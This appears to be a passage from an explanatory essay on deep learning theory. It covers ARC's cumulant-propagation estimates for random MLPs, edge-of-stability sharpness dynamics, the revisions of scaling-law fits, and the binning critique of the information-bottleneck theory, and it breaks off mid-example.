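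*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea by estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \dots, \sqrt{120}$. With no information, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so it averages 4.5 and the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. After all twenty digits are proved, the estimate equals the true sum, 78. The first proof was valid, but it moved the estimate away from the true sum. No estimator can avoid this entirely, so whether an argument improves or worsens a single estimate is weak evidence of the argument's quality.

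### Cumulants, with two neurons

In a network, the corrections mostly concern how activations vary together. Cumulants are statistics that describe this. The first-order cumulant of $X$ is its mean. The second-order cumulants are the variance of $X$ and the covariance of $X$ and $Y$, which is defined by

$$E[XY] = E[X]\,E[Y] + \mathrm{Cov}(X,Y).$$

The presumption of independence sets the last term to zero. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness and three-way relationships, and higher-order cumulants measure other features of shape and relationships among more variables. For a bell curve, every cumulant above the second order is zero.

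If $z$ is a standard normal number, the neurons $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ each have a mean of $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$. Here $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$ is a common choice for the nonlinear function. If the neurons were independent, their product would average $0.399^2 \approx 0.159$. But one of the two is always zero, so the true average is 0. Their covariance is $-0.159$, and adding it to the independence estimate gives the true average.

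An estimator has to calculate that covariance from what it knows about the inputs. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, use a series for this. For two standard normal inputs with covariance $c$, the covariance after ReLU is

$$\frac{c}{4} + \frac{c^2}{4\pi} + \frac{c^4}{48\pi} + \cdots$$

Here $c = -1$, and the running total is $-0.250$, then $-0.170$, then $-0.164$, approaching $-0.159$. In a random network of large width $n$, two different neurons usually have a covariance of about $1/\sqrt n$. At a width of 256 that is about 0.06, so the second term is 2 per cent of the first, and dropping every term after the first adds little error. For a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself, $c = 1$ at every width. The first term gives 0.25, but the true variance is 0.341, and widening the network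 does not reduce that error.

Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$. The simplest estimate of its mean output assumes that $h_1 + h_2 - 1$ is normally distributed. Including the third and higher cumulants refines the estimate.

| What the estimate includes | Mean output |
|---|---|
| Means and variances of $h_1$ and $h_2$, presumed independent | 0.238 |
| Their covariance as well | 0.153 |
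| The input's third cumulant as well | 0.165 |
| The leading fourth-cumulant term as well | 0.158 |
| True value | 0.167 |

Adding the fourth-cumulant term alone makes the estimate worse. Another term, proportional to the square of the third cumulant, nearly cancels it, and including both gives 0.165 again. A theorist who truncates such a series therefore needs to know which terms to include together. The bell-curve assumption is also weakest here, because the neuron adds up only two activations.

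### Carrying the estimate through many layers

Wu and colleagues work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical AI safety research. Their networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, as in the digit network. They draw the weights at random, with variance $2/n$ for width $n$, and the inputs from a bell curve. They want to estimate the mean output of one particular network over all inputs. Most infinite-width theory fixes the input and averages over random networks, so its formulas do not give this mean.

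Their method, cumulant propagation, starts from the known cumulants of the inputs. Multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ transforms them by an exact rule. For example, a covariance matrix $C$ becomes $W C W^\top$. For the nonlinear function, the program cuts short a series like the one above and keeps only cumulants up to a chosen order $K$. It returns the mean at the last layer without running any input through the network.

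The errors come from the nonlinear steps. Each one discards some information, so the next layer starts from slightly wrong cumulants and then discards more. For $L$ hidden layers, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, as a fraction of the output's variance, is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$. If they are right, the estimate gets more accurate as the network gets wider and less accurate as it gets deeper, and both effects grow with $K$.

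Their error analysis also led them to change the algorithm. They found that the plain version would make errors that do not shrink with width, because of terms in which the same neuron appears more than once, like the variance in the example. They added a separate, more accurate calculation for those terms and, for odd $K$, a number that summarizes the next order of cumulants. With both changes, the measured error fell roughly as $1/n^K$ at large widths. Without them, the error stopped falling, as they had predicted. This is good evidence for the analysis, since a mistaken one would probably have led to a different prediction.

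### Errors that nobody can predict

A good estimate should use everything the estimator knows. Christiano and colleagues express this in the 2024 paper as the principle of unpredictable errors: if an estimator could predict that its answer was 10 per cent too high, it should already have lowered it. They write $G(Y \mid \Pi)$ for the estimate of $Y$ given a set of arguments $\Pi$. If $\Pi'$ is a smaller set drawn from $\Pi$, they ask that

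$$G(G(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi') = G(Y \mid \Pi').$$

In the digit problem, the estimator's current estimate is 90, so its estimate of what it will output once given the proof about $\sqrt{101}$ should also be 90. This mirrors the law of iterated expectations. A second condition, error orthogonality, requires the error also to be uncorrelated with the estimator's other estimates. Otherwise, adding some multiple of one of those estimates would improve the answer.

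These conditions are hard to use as tests. An estimator could satisfy the first by handling questions about its own output as a special case. Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider accuracy, which requires errors to average zero, or to be uncorrelated with chosen predictors, over a specified set of problems. They prove that finding an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard for one simple-looking task, estimating the average product of several jointly normal variables, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for it. Approximate accuracy is feasible in some cases.

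Unpredictable errors can still be large. Guessing 90 for every sum of twenty random digits gives errors that average zero, but the guess contains no information about any particular sum. A useful estimator must also be precise relative to the computing time it uses.

### The matching sampling principle

Random sampling is a natural benchmark. To estimate a network's mean output, an engineer can run the network on $N$ random inputs and average the outputs. If the outputs have standard deviation $\sigma$, the typical error is $\sigma/\sqrt N$. If $\sigma = 1$, an error of 0.01 requires 10,000 samples, and an error of 0.001 requires a million.

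ARC's 2025 progress report *Competing with sampling* proposes that every architecture has an estimator that can match sampling for any choice of weights, provided it is given a suitable explanation of those weights. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights. Given the computing time for $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, the estimator's mean squared error must be at most $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output. ARC also wants estimators that do better than sampling, because sampling cannot measure the probability of catastrophic outputs that are too rare to appear in a sample.

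The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which ARC has not defined formally. Roughly, it must not assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose the only available argument predicts an average output of 0, and the estimator then runs 100 of a network's $2^n$ possible inputs and gets 1 each time. A sampler would estimate an average of 1, but a mechanistic estimator would return $100/2^n$, because it would still predict an average of 0 for the inputs it had not run. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and a mechanistic estimator should need that explanation to estimate 1.

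ARC argues for the principle on the grounds that a discrepancy too large for chance must have a cause. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might have an output that averages 0.49, though a simple argument predicts 0.50. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. One possible cause is that different parts of the circuit share inputs, which makes them correlated, and an explanation could include this fact. Another is that only ten of the input bits matter. The explanation could then list those bits, and the estimator could run all 1,024 combinations. These examples make the principle plausible, but they don't establish that every discrepancy has a cause short enough to write down.

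### Results for random networks

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks from 4 to 256 neurons wide, with 2 to 12 hidden layers, and averaged over five random networks of each kind. They estimated the true means from about 17 billion samples per network. At a width of 256 and with equal numbers of arithmetic operations, their best versions compared with sampling as follows.

| Hidden layers | Mean squared error compared with sampling |
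|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Larger than sampling's once $K$ reaches 4 |

They also proved that for any fixed depth, a version of the method reaches a sufficiently small target error with about $1/n$ as many operations as sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, which exclude ReLU, so the experiments both illustrate the result and extend it to a case the proof doesn't cover. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the programs often take longer than sampling on real hardware, because nobody has seriously optimized them.

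Sampling still has one practical advantage, which is that the spread of the samples indicates how wrong their average is likely to be. A cumulant estimate has no error bar, so Wu and colleagues needed those 17 billion samples to find out how good their estimates were.

Depth is the main obstacle. In 2026 ARC announced a public contest for estimating the mean output of random networks. It acknowledged that its own methods break down as depth grows, but strongly expected the best possible algorithm to avoid sampling. The first prize round used networks 256 wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd, which runs the contest, reports in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* that variations on sampling tended to do best. It then changed the networks to 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep to make cumulant methods more competitive. If cumulant methods win the second round, which closes on 17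 October 2026, that would therefore confirm that they do well on wide, shallower networks, but it would not overturn the first round's result for narrower, deeper ones.

In *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026), a contestant called jamesrahenry surveyed the published methods with help from a language model. One team, Puffi, found that the error grew with depth roughly as $L^{2.7}$ when it tracked three orders of cumulants and as $L^{4.1}$ when it tracked four, close to Wu and colleagues' conjectured $L^K$. Because of this faster growth, tracking the fourth order helps in shallow networks but can increase the error in deep ones. Puffi's variant, which compressed the fourth-order information into a few numbers, cut the error at layer 32 by 77 per cent compared with the three-order method. Its error was still about eight times that of a sampling scheme that spreads its inputs evenly.

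Cumulants do appear to win at the second shape. In *Everything we tried*, a contestant called 504aldo reports scores about 200 times better than pure sampling, though a language model wrote the code and nobody has independently checked the comparison. The method is also no longer purely derived, because it replaces a computationally intensive part of the fourth-order calculation with a multiple of the covariance, using one constant per layer fitted to eight networks. This reduces the error from $4.20 \times 10^{-8}$ to $2.23 \times 10^{-8}$, compared with $2.04 \times 10^{-8}$ for the full calculation. Another contestant tested the proportionality and found that it almost vanished in the deep layers, but the two contestants had measured different quantities, and 504aldo corrected a mislabelled claim in the notes. Nobody has explained why the proportionality holds, so there is no basis for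 predicting when it will hold.

### Trained networks

Training creates the kind of structure that a presumption of independence leaves out. In a random network, the low-order cumulants carry most of the information. According to ARC, training can make particular high-order cumulants important, so the estimator would need advice about which ones to track. ARC hopes to update this advice after every training step. It compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, but it does not yet have the inductive step.

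The closest attempt involves a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress but no complete solution. Part of its plan is to store a compact description of the function in the explanation, then calculate the output's cumulants from that description. The remaining difficulty is that an infinite sum is slow to approximate unless the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input.

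Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a network, by adjusting an 8-neuron-wide "student" to imitate a random 16-neuron-wide "teacher". This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect the estimates lose accuracy as the student's weights move away from their random starting values. They credit Fischer and colleagues with training small digit classifiers in a similar way in 2022, using only means and covariances. So the approach can be useful beyond random weights, but nobody has shown that it outperforms sampling on a deep trained network.

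### Choosing arguments to get the desired answer

If an estimate depends on which arguments the estimator receives, someone can bias it by choosing which arguments to supply. In the example of the twenty square roots, the digits add up to 78, and the nine digits that are 5 or more add up to 60. Someone who wants a high estimate can supply correct proofs of those nine and omit the rest, and the estimator returns $60 + 11 \times 4.5 = 109.5$. Supplying only correct proofs of the other eleven gives 58.5.

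One remedy is to let opponents add arguments, which is why a heuristic estimator takes a set of arguments. Adding the missing proofs would bring either estimate back to 78. However, this works only if somebody has the missing arguments and a motive to supply them. For a large network, the person who proposes an explanation may be the only one who has studied the network.

Such selection also makes it harder to judge how reliable heuristic arguments have been in mathematics. Christiano and colleagues sampled a list of unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 per cent of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal definition they could not rule out their own bias or tell how often equally convincing arguments support false conclusions. Their main open problem is to find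 an estimator that accepts good arguments but not spurious ones.

The matching sampling principle had a cruder loophole, since an explanation could simply state the network's average output. ARC closed it by giving the network a second input, a context, and requiring good estimates on average over random contexts. An explanation of limited length cannot list the answers for a huge number of contexts. In another version, a fixed algorithm produces the explanation while it observes training, using a similar amount of compute to the training itself. This restricts cherry-picking because the algorithm has to work on average over many training runs, so nobody can tailor the arguments to one of them. ARC does not yet have an algorithm that meets this requirement for deep networks.

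A researcher at ARC offers a more general defence, that whenever a heuristic argument fails, a more sophisticated argument would explain the failure. As it stands, this claim is close to guesswork in the sense defined earlier, because any failure is compatible with it if the better argument might not have been found yet. The same researcher admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of such structure, and says that continued failure on simple cases would be "a huge red flag". Mathematicians could try to refute a more precise version of the claim, the computational no-coincidence conjecture. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes studying the conjecture in random networks whose activation functions average zero, because the outputs of these networks are nearly independent.

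## Finding numerical regularities and extrapolating them

A theorist can also start by measuring some quantity in many training runs, then look for a simple formula that fits it and use that formula to predict new runs. Simon and colleagues warn that most large-scale statistics of a network follow no simple law, or seem not to until someone plots them against the right quantity. Two exceptions are the curvature of the loss during training and the final loss of a language model. Researchers found the formulas for both by experiment. Theorists can now explain most of the curvature formula, but nobody knows why the loss formula holds, so it is much harder to judge how far to trust the loss formula.

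### Sharpness and the threshold 2/η

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to each pair of weights. Each of its eigenvectors is a direction in weight space, and the matching eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction. The sharpness, $S$, is the largest eigenvalue.

Suppose the loss along the sharpest direction is a parabola, $\tfrac12 S x^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the bottom. The gradient is $Sx$, so a step of gradient descent gives

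$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta S x_t = (1 - \eta S)\,x_t.$$

Each step multiplies the error by $1 - \eta S$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $S$ is the curvature. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive curvature means $S < 2/\eta$. At a step size of 0.02, the threshold is 100. If the curvature is 90, the factor is −0.8, so each step crosses the minimum and lands a fifth closer to it, and after 20 steps the error is about 1 per cent of its original size. If the curvature is 110, the factor is −1.2, so each step lands a fifth further away, and after 20 steps the error is about 38 times its original size.

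On a quadratic loss with many weights, gradient descent behaves this way independently along each eigenvector, so a single direction with curvature above $2/\eta$ makes training diverge. Textbooks therefore recommended keeping the step size below $2/S$.

### The edge of stability

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured sharpness during full-batch training, in which every step uses the gradient over all the training data. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and learned to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With a very small step size, the sharpness rose through almost all of training, a pattern they named progressive sharpening.

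With a step size of 0.01, the sharpness rose to the threshold of 200. The weights then swung back and forth along the sharpest direction, farther each time, as they would on a quadratic. About 215 steps later the loss spiked. On a quadratic the swings would have kept growing, but here the loss resumed falling, though unevenly, while the sharpness stayed at about 200. This regime is called the edge of stability. The same pattern appeared in eleven network designs trained on the images, in deep linear networks and in a transformer trained on text.

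Two further experiments make it unlikely that the sharpness levels off at the stability threshold by coincidence. First, they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of training. The sharpness immediately started to rise again and levelled off at the new threshold of 300. Second, they added momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. For a momentum setting $m$, the quadratic calculation gives a threshold of $(2+2m)/\eta$ for Polyak momentum and $(2+2m)/(\eta(1+2m))$ for Nesterov momentum. At $\eta = 0.01$ and $m = 0.9$, these are 380 and 136, one well above the plain threshold of 200 and the other well below it. In every run the sharpness levelled off at the predicted value.

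The result matters for theory because many convergence proofs assume that sharpness stays below $2/\eta$. The proofs are valid, but they cover only step sizes too small to be practical. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG image network with steps small enough to approximate continuous motion, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay below the threshold throughout, ordinary gradient descent would have needed a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, it finished the same training in 329 steps.

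The formula applies only in a limited regime. Engineers usually train with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Under SGD, the sharpness does not settle at a value that researchers can predict from the settings, although larger steps and smaller batches keep it lower. Sharpness also tends to fall at the end of training with the cross-entropy loss, the $-\log p$ loss described earlier. Cohen and colleagues did not claim that sharpness predicts how well a network does on new data.

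### Why the sharpness stops rising

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, found the explanation in a term that the quadratic approximation leaves out. Suppose the weights are at a distance $x$ from a reference point $w$ along the sharpest direction $u$. To third order in the loss, the gradient there is

$$\nabla L(w + xu) \approx \nabla L(w) + xS\,u + \tfrac12 x^2\, \nabla S(w).$$

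The middle term causes the swings. The last term contains the gradient of the sharpness, and gradient descent subtracts this term, so every step also moves the weights towards lower sharpness. Because this push depends on $x^2$, it does not cancel out when $x$ changes sign, and it strengthens quickly as the swings grow.

Let $y$ be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, let $g$ be the length of $\nabla S$, and let $p = -\nabla L \cdot \nabla S$, which measures how strongly ordinary training pushes the sharpness up. Then

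$$x_{t+1} \approx -(1 + \eta y_t)\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} \approx y_t + \eta\left(p - \tfrac12 g^2 x_t^2\right).$$

For example, with $\eta = 0.02$, $p = 50$ and $g = 1{,}000$, the sharpness rises by 1 per step while $x$ is tiny. Once the sharpness passes 100, the swings start to grow. When they reach 0.01, the two pushes balance, and at 0.02 the sharpness falls by 3 per step. Once the sharpness drops below 100, the swings shrink and the cycle begins again. In continuous time, a change of variables turns these equations into ecologists' predator-prey equations.

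Damian and colleagues proved that a more careful version of these equations predicts the loss and sharpness to a good approximation for a limited number of steps. The proof assumes that $p$ is positive, that only one eigenvalue has reached the threshold, and that the higher derivatives of the loss are well behaved. They checked the assumptions about derivatives numerically, and the predictions closely matched training runs of a perceptron, an image network and a small transformer. A bound on the fourth derivative failed in some other experiments, especially with a logistic loss, so they generalised the equations to cover those cases.

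### Central flows

In most runs several eigenvalues reach the threshold. The swings in different directions then affect one another, often chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, stopped trying to predict each swing and predicted the average path instead. When they averaged the gradient over the swings, the middle term vanished, because $x$ averages zero. The last term remained, with $x^2$ replaced by its average, $\sigma^2$:

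$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac12 \sigma^2\, \nabla S(w)\right].$$

They called this smooth path the central flow. To find $\sigma^2$, they required the sharpness to stay at $2/\eta$ once it reached that value, which happens only if $\sigma^2 = 2p/g^2$. In the example above, $\sigma^2$ is 0.0001, so a typical swing is 0.01, which is again the balance point. When several eigenvalues are at the threshold, $\sigma^2$ becomes a matrix of variances and covariances, and similar conditions determine it uniquely.

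The central flow has no free parameters, meaning numbers fitted to data. However, its derivation assumes the plateau at $2/\eta$, so the flow's own plateau is not evidence for the theory. The evidence comes from quantities that the derivation did not assume, such as the size of the swings in each direction and the average training loss, which should exceed the loss on the central flow by $\sigma^2/\eta$, or 0.005 in the example. The hardest test is predicting the weights themselves. Cohen and Damian's team ran gradient descent and its central flow from the same starting weights on six architectures, and compared both with gradient flow, the smooth path that ignores the swings. The central flow generally stayed close to gradient descent's weights, while gradient flow drifted away.

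The flow also permits experiments that the real optimizer does not. RMSProp is an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. In RMSProp's central flow, the team could switch off the push towards lower curvature that the swings cause and leave everything else alone. The flow then entered sharper regions, where it had to take smaller steps, and it trained more slowly. In these experiments, then, the push caused by the swings made training faster.

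The team describes the derivation as non-rigorous and relies on experiments for evidence. The experiments also show that the approximation gets worse as the learning rate grows and often fails in networks with ReLU neurons, whose response has a sharp corner. It is less accurate with cross-entropy than with squared error, for reasons the team cannot explain. Most commercial training falls outside the conditions studied, because the approximation does not yet cover random batches or momentum and takes so much computation that the team tested it only on small networks.

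### Why the sharpness rises in the first place

All of this assumes progressive sharpening, which a toy case shows can happen. In the two-layer linear network that Saxe and colleagues solved, a single mode of strength $s$ has the loss $\tfrac12(s - ab)^2$. When $a = b$, the Hessian has eigenvalues $s - u$ and $3u - s$, where $u = ab$. For a mode of strength 4, the sharpness therefore starts near 4, falls to 2 when the network has learned half of the mode, and ends at 8. It ends higher because the weights have grown, and each layer's weights multiply the effect of a change in the other's.

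This accounts for a doubling, but the sharpness of the VGG network rose about 350-fold. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reviews several proofs for other simple models, mostly two-layer linear networks. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) adds a proof for a nonlinear model, but its theorem requires the starting weights to lie in narrow ranges. For realistic networks, researchers mainly have more numerical regularities. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports that sharpening is stronger with more data, more layers or larger batches. It omits width because findings about its effect conflict. Theorists can therefore predict where the sharpness will stop, but not how fast it will get there or whether it will get there in a given network.

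### Scaling laws and their revisions

Scaling laws are less well understood. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the test loss of language models follows power laws in the number of weights (also called parameters), the amount of training text and the amount of computation, as long as the other quantities are not the bottleneck. For the number of weights, the power law has the form $L = A N^{-\alpha}$, where $L$ is the test loss, $N$ is the number of weights, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants. Multiplying $N$ by ten always divides $L$ by the same factor, so the graph is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

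They concluded from the fits that the best model size grows as computation to the power 0.73. With a hundred times more computation, an engineer should therefore train a model 29 times as large on 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the analysis and concluded that model size and text should grow equally, each by a factor of ten for the same hundredfold increase. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, outperformed the 280-billion-weight Gopher using about the same amount of training computation.

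Both teams had fitted smooth curves to large numbers of runs, yet their advice differed greatly. Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song traced most of the difference to Kaplan's team leaving the embedding layer out of its count of weights. That layer holds a large share of the weights in a small model but a negligible share in a big one. Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced the older result and then removed the discrepancy by correcting three other choices: the team had ignored the computation in the last layer, used a warm-up that was too long for small models, and not retuned the optimizer at each size.

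All these choices distort the results for small models more than those for large ones. This changes the slope of the fitted line but adds little scatter, so the line can fit the points well even though its slope is wrong.

In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation, found problems with the newer fit too. They recovered data points from a graph in the Hoffmann paper and refitted one of its formulas. The published fit matched the recovered data poorly, and its error bars were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, when Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. The refit agreed better with that team's other two methods, so it still supported the advice to scale model size and training text equally.

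### Fitting a curve and extending it

With unlimited training text, the published Hoffmann formula becomes

$$L(N) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}.$$

The constant 1.69 is a floor that larger models cannot get below, since nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. Suppose this formula is exactly true, and an analyst who does not know it measures models with $10^7$, $10^8$ and $10^9$ parameters, then fits a pure power law, with no floor, through the results for the smallest and the largest.

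| Parameters | True loss | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| $10^7$ | 3.38 | 3.38 |
| $10^8$ | 2.46 | 2.63 |
| $10^9$ | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| $10^{10}$ | 1.85 | 1.59 |
| $10^{12}$ | 1.72 | 0.96 |

The line misses the middle point by only about 7 per cent, but at $10^{12}$ parameters it predicts a loss of 0.96, far below the floor.

She could catch the mistake by checking the residuals, the gaps between the measurements and the curve. If the curve has the right form, the residuals should scatter at random. If she fits a straight line to many points from this formula, the residuals will be positive at both ends and negative in the middle, which shows that the data bend.

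Over a narrow range of model sizes, a loss curve that bends away from a power law can look like one. A power law drawn through the losses at $10^7$ and $10^8$ parameters misses the loss at the midpoint by only 2 per cent, which could be mistaken for noise. A researcher should therefore fit the curve without the largest runs and then try to predict them. The same power law predicts a loss of 1.79 at $10^9$ parameters, which is 12 per cent too low. Setting aside runs at random would be a weaker test of extrapolation, because most of them would lie between runs used in the fit.

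Next she should compare different kinds of curve. A power law with a floor has three free parameters, so it can pass through all three of her points exactly. That fit is not evidence for the power law, because almost any other three-parameter curve could fit the points equally well. She needs more runs than parameters, and preferably a held-out run for which the candidate curves predict different results.

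Even with the right form, small measurement errors grow when the fit is extrapolated. If her measurement at $10^8$ is 1 per cent too high, the fitted floor falls to 1.60. If it is 1 per cent too low, the floor rises to 1.76. The fitted exponent varies from 0.30 to 0.38, and the prediction at $10^{12}$ from 1.66 to 1.78. Under the true formula, going from $10^{10}$ to $10^{12}$ parameters lowers the loss by only 0.13, so an uncertainty of 0.12 is nearly as large as the gain she wants to predict. The real constants call for the same caution, since the Epoch AI refit raised the estimated floor from 1.69 to 1.82.

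She can estimate such a range by refitting the curve to many random resamples of her runs. This accounts for measurement noise but not for the possibility that the form is wrong or that small models were trained badly, so she should also report the predictions of the rival forms. She should also state the range of model sizes she used, because readers need to know how far the prediction extends the curve. A prediction at $10^{12}$ from runs up to $10^9$ extends it a thousandfold.

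### From loss to useful tasks

People mostly care about what a model can do, so engineers try to predict its downstream performance, meaning its scores on tests such as answering questions. They usually fit these scores to the model's loss on ordinary text. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39 per cent) improved in the smooth way that a standard formula describes. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend. The 39 per cent measures how many curves had the expected shape, not how many forecasts succeeded, but a forecast based on the formula has little support when the curve has a different shape.

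Some irregularities come from how people score a test. Suppose an answer is correct only if all ten of its words are right, and a model gets each word right independently with probability $q$. Its expected score is $q^{10}$, so three models with $q$ of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would score about 0.1, 3 and 35 per cent. Someone who saw only the first two scores would hardly expect the third, but measuring $q$ directly would show steady progress. Lourie and colleagues note that changing the metric helps in some cases, but that other jumps remain whatever the metric.

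Lourie and colleagues also found that choices that seem harmless can reverse a result. To compare models trained on different collections of text, researchers measure every model's loss on some common text. On one question-answering test, which of two training collections looked better depended on whether that common text was web pages or computer code. Of ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies, three showed clearly different trends in each. One trend was missing from the second study only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. This evidence comes from two projects, which may share biases. Lourie and colleagues also acknowledge that better methods could make such predictions reliable.

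Training models on the same data seems to help. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that such models have similar abilities when they have the same loss, even if their size, architecture or training settings differ. An engineer can therefore use loss to compare these models within the range she has tested, but she still doesn't know the shape of the curve beyond it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to do without a fixed formula, but it still describes reliable downstream prediction as unsolved.

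### Looking for a mechanism

A good fit on its own justifies predictions between the measured points and, with some risk, a little beyond them, but many causes can produce the same curve. One proposal is that a model learns many separate skills in order of how often the text requires them. If the $k$th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to $k^{-1.3}$, then a model that has learned the first $n$ skills has a remaining loss proportional to the sum of the frequencies of the skills it hasn't learned. That sum is roughly proportional to $n^{-0.3}$, so the loss follows a power law. Simon and colleagues list other explanations for power laws, including the geometry of the data and the way networks pack many features into few neurons.

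Predicting the exponent of a power law is a better test of an explanation than predicting only that the relationship is a power law. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted the exponent for the case where only the amount of text limits performance. They measured two properties of the text in terms of tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model processes.

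The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance $n$ between them, roughly as $n^{-\beta}$. In a sample of $P$ tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about $P^{-1/2}$. A model can therefore learn only from correlations that exceed this noise, which extend to a distance

$$n^* \approx P^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

The second property is how much a longer context helps. With $n$ previous tokens available, the uncertainty about the next one exceeds its minimum by about $n^{-\gamma}$. If a model makes nearly full use of the context up to $n^*$, substituting $n^*$ for $n$ gives

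$$L(P) - L_\infty \approx P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss with unlimited text. If $\gamma$ were 0.3 and $\beta$ were 1, ten times more text would extend the useful context about threefold and cut the excess loss by 29 per cent.

They tested the formula on two kinds of transformer, which they trained from scratch on a collection of simple children's stories and a set of Wikipedia articles. The predicted slopes agreed well with the measured ones. They also tested a more demanding prediction by measuring the loss separately for each context length. This gave a family of quite different curves, which fell approximately on top of one another when rescaled using only $\beta$ and $\gamma$, as the theory requires.

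Cagnetta and colleagues say that the theory has no free parameters, and they did not adjust any number to match the scaling law. However, $\gamma$ does not come from the text alone. Counting every possible long context is infeasible, so they estimated $\gamma$ by fitting how loss fell with context length in the network trained on the most data. The theory thus predicts how loss depends on the amount of text partly from how loss depends on context length. This is still a prediction, and $\gamma$ came out nearly the same for three architectures, which suggests that it is a property of the text. The evidence comes from only two small collections of text, though, and the theory doesn't cover the effects of model size or computation. Simon and colleagues, who cite this work as progress, conclude that no theory can yet predict the exponents across realistic settings.

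The law should fail when the assumptions behind its derivation are false. One assumption is that the network learns to use short contexts quickly, which Cagnetta and colleagues expect to be false for shallow networks and kernel methods. Another is that $n^*$ is much smaller than the longest context the network can read. Once $n^*$ approaches that length, more training text can no longer extend the useful context, and the loss should stop following the predicted line. In their experiments, agreement with the prediction was best for the networks with the longest contexts.

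## Checking that a measured quantity means what the theory says

Anyone who computes a language model's loss on a fixed text gets the same number. But many theories concern quantities such as the information in a layer or the complexity of a solution, which researchers have to measure through a proxy. A proxy can behave as a theory predicts because of how researchers computed it, even if the theory is false.

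### The information bottleneck

Mutual information, $I(X;T)$, is the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another. According to the information bottleneck theory of deep learning, a good hidden layer $T$ keeps information about the label $Y$ and discards other information about the input $X$.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked both quantities during training. Their networks had up to seven hidden layers, narrowing from 12 neurons to 2, and used tanh, which squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. Each input was a pattern of 12 zeros and ones. At first $I(T;Y)$ rose as the network fitted the labels. Then $I(X;T)$ fell over a much longer period. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this second phase compression, attributed it to the noise in stochastic gradient descent, and believed it was largely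 why the networks did not overfit.

Identifying one of the 4,096 equally likely inputs takes $\log_2 4096 = 12$ bits. Because the network is deterministic, a layer contains all 12 bits throughout training if every input produces different activations. To get a number that could change, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each neuron's range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each activation fell into.

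With 30 bins per neuron, a layer of three neurons has $30^3 = 27{,}000$ cells. If all 4,096 inputs fall into different cells, the measured information is 12 bits. Suppose training then enlarges the weights until every activation is close to −1 or 1. The inputs now occupy only the two end bins of each neuron, or $2^3 = 8$ cells, so the measured information is at most 3 bits. The unrounded activations may still all differ, in which case the layer has lost no information.

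Saxe, Bansal and colleagues traced the reported compression to this effect in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, updated from a 2018 conference paper). Their simplest model is a single neuron, $h = \tanh(wx)$, with normally distributed input $x$. With 30 bins, their formula gives these values.

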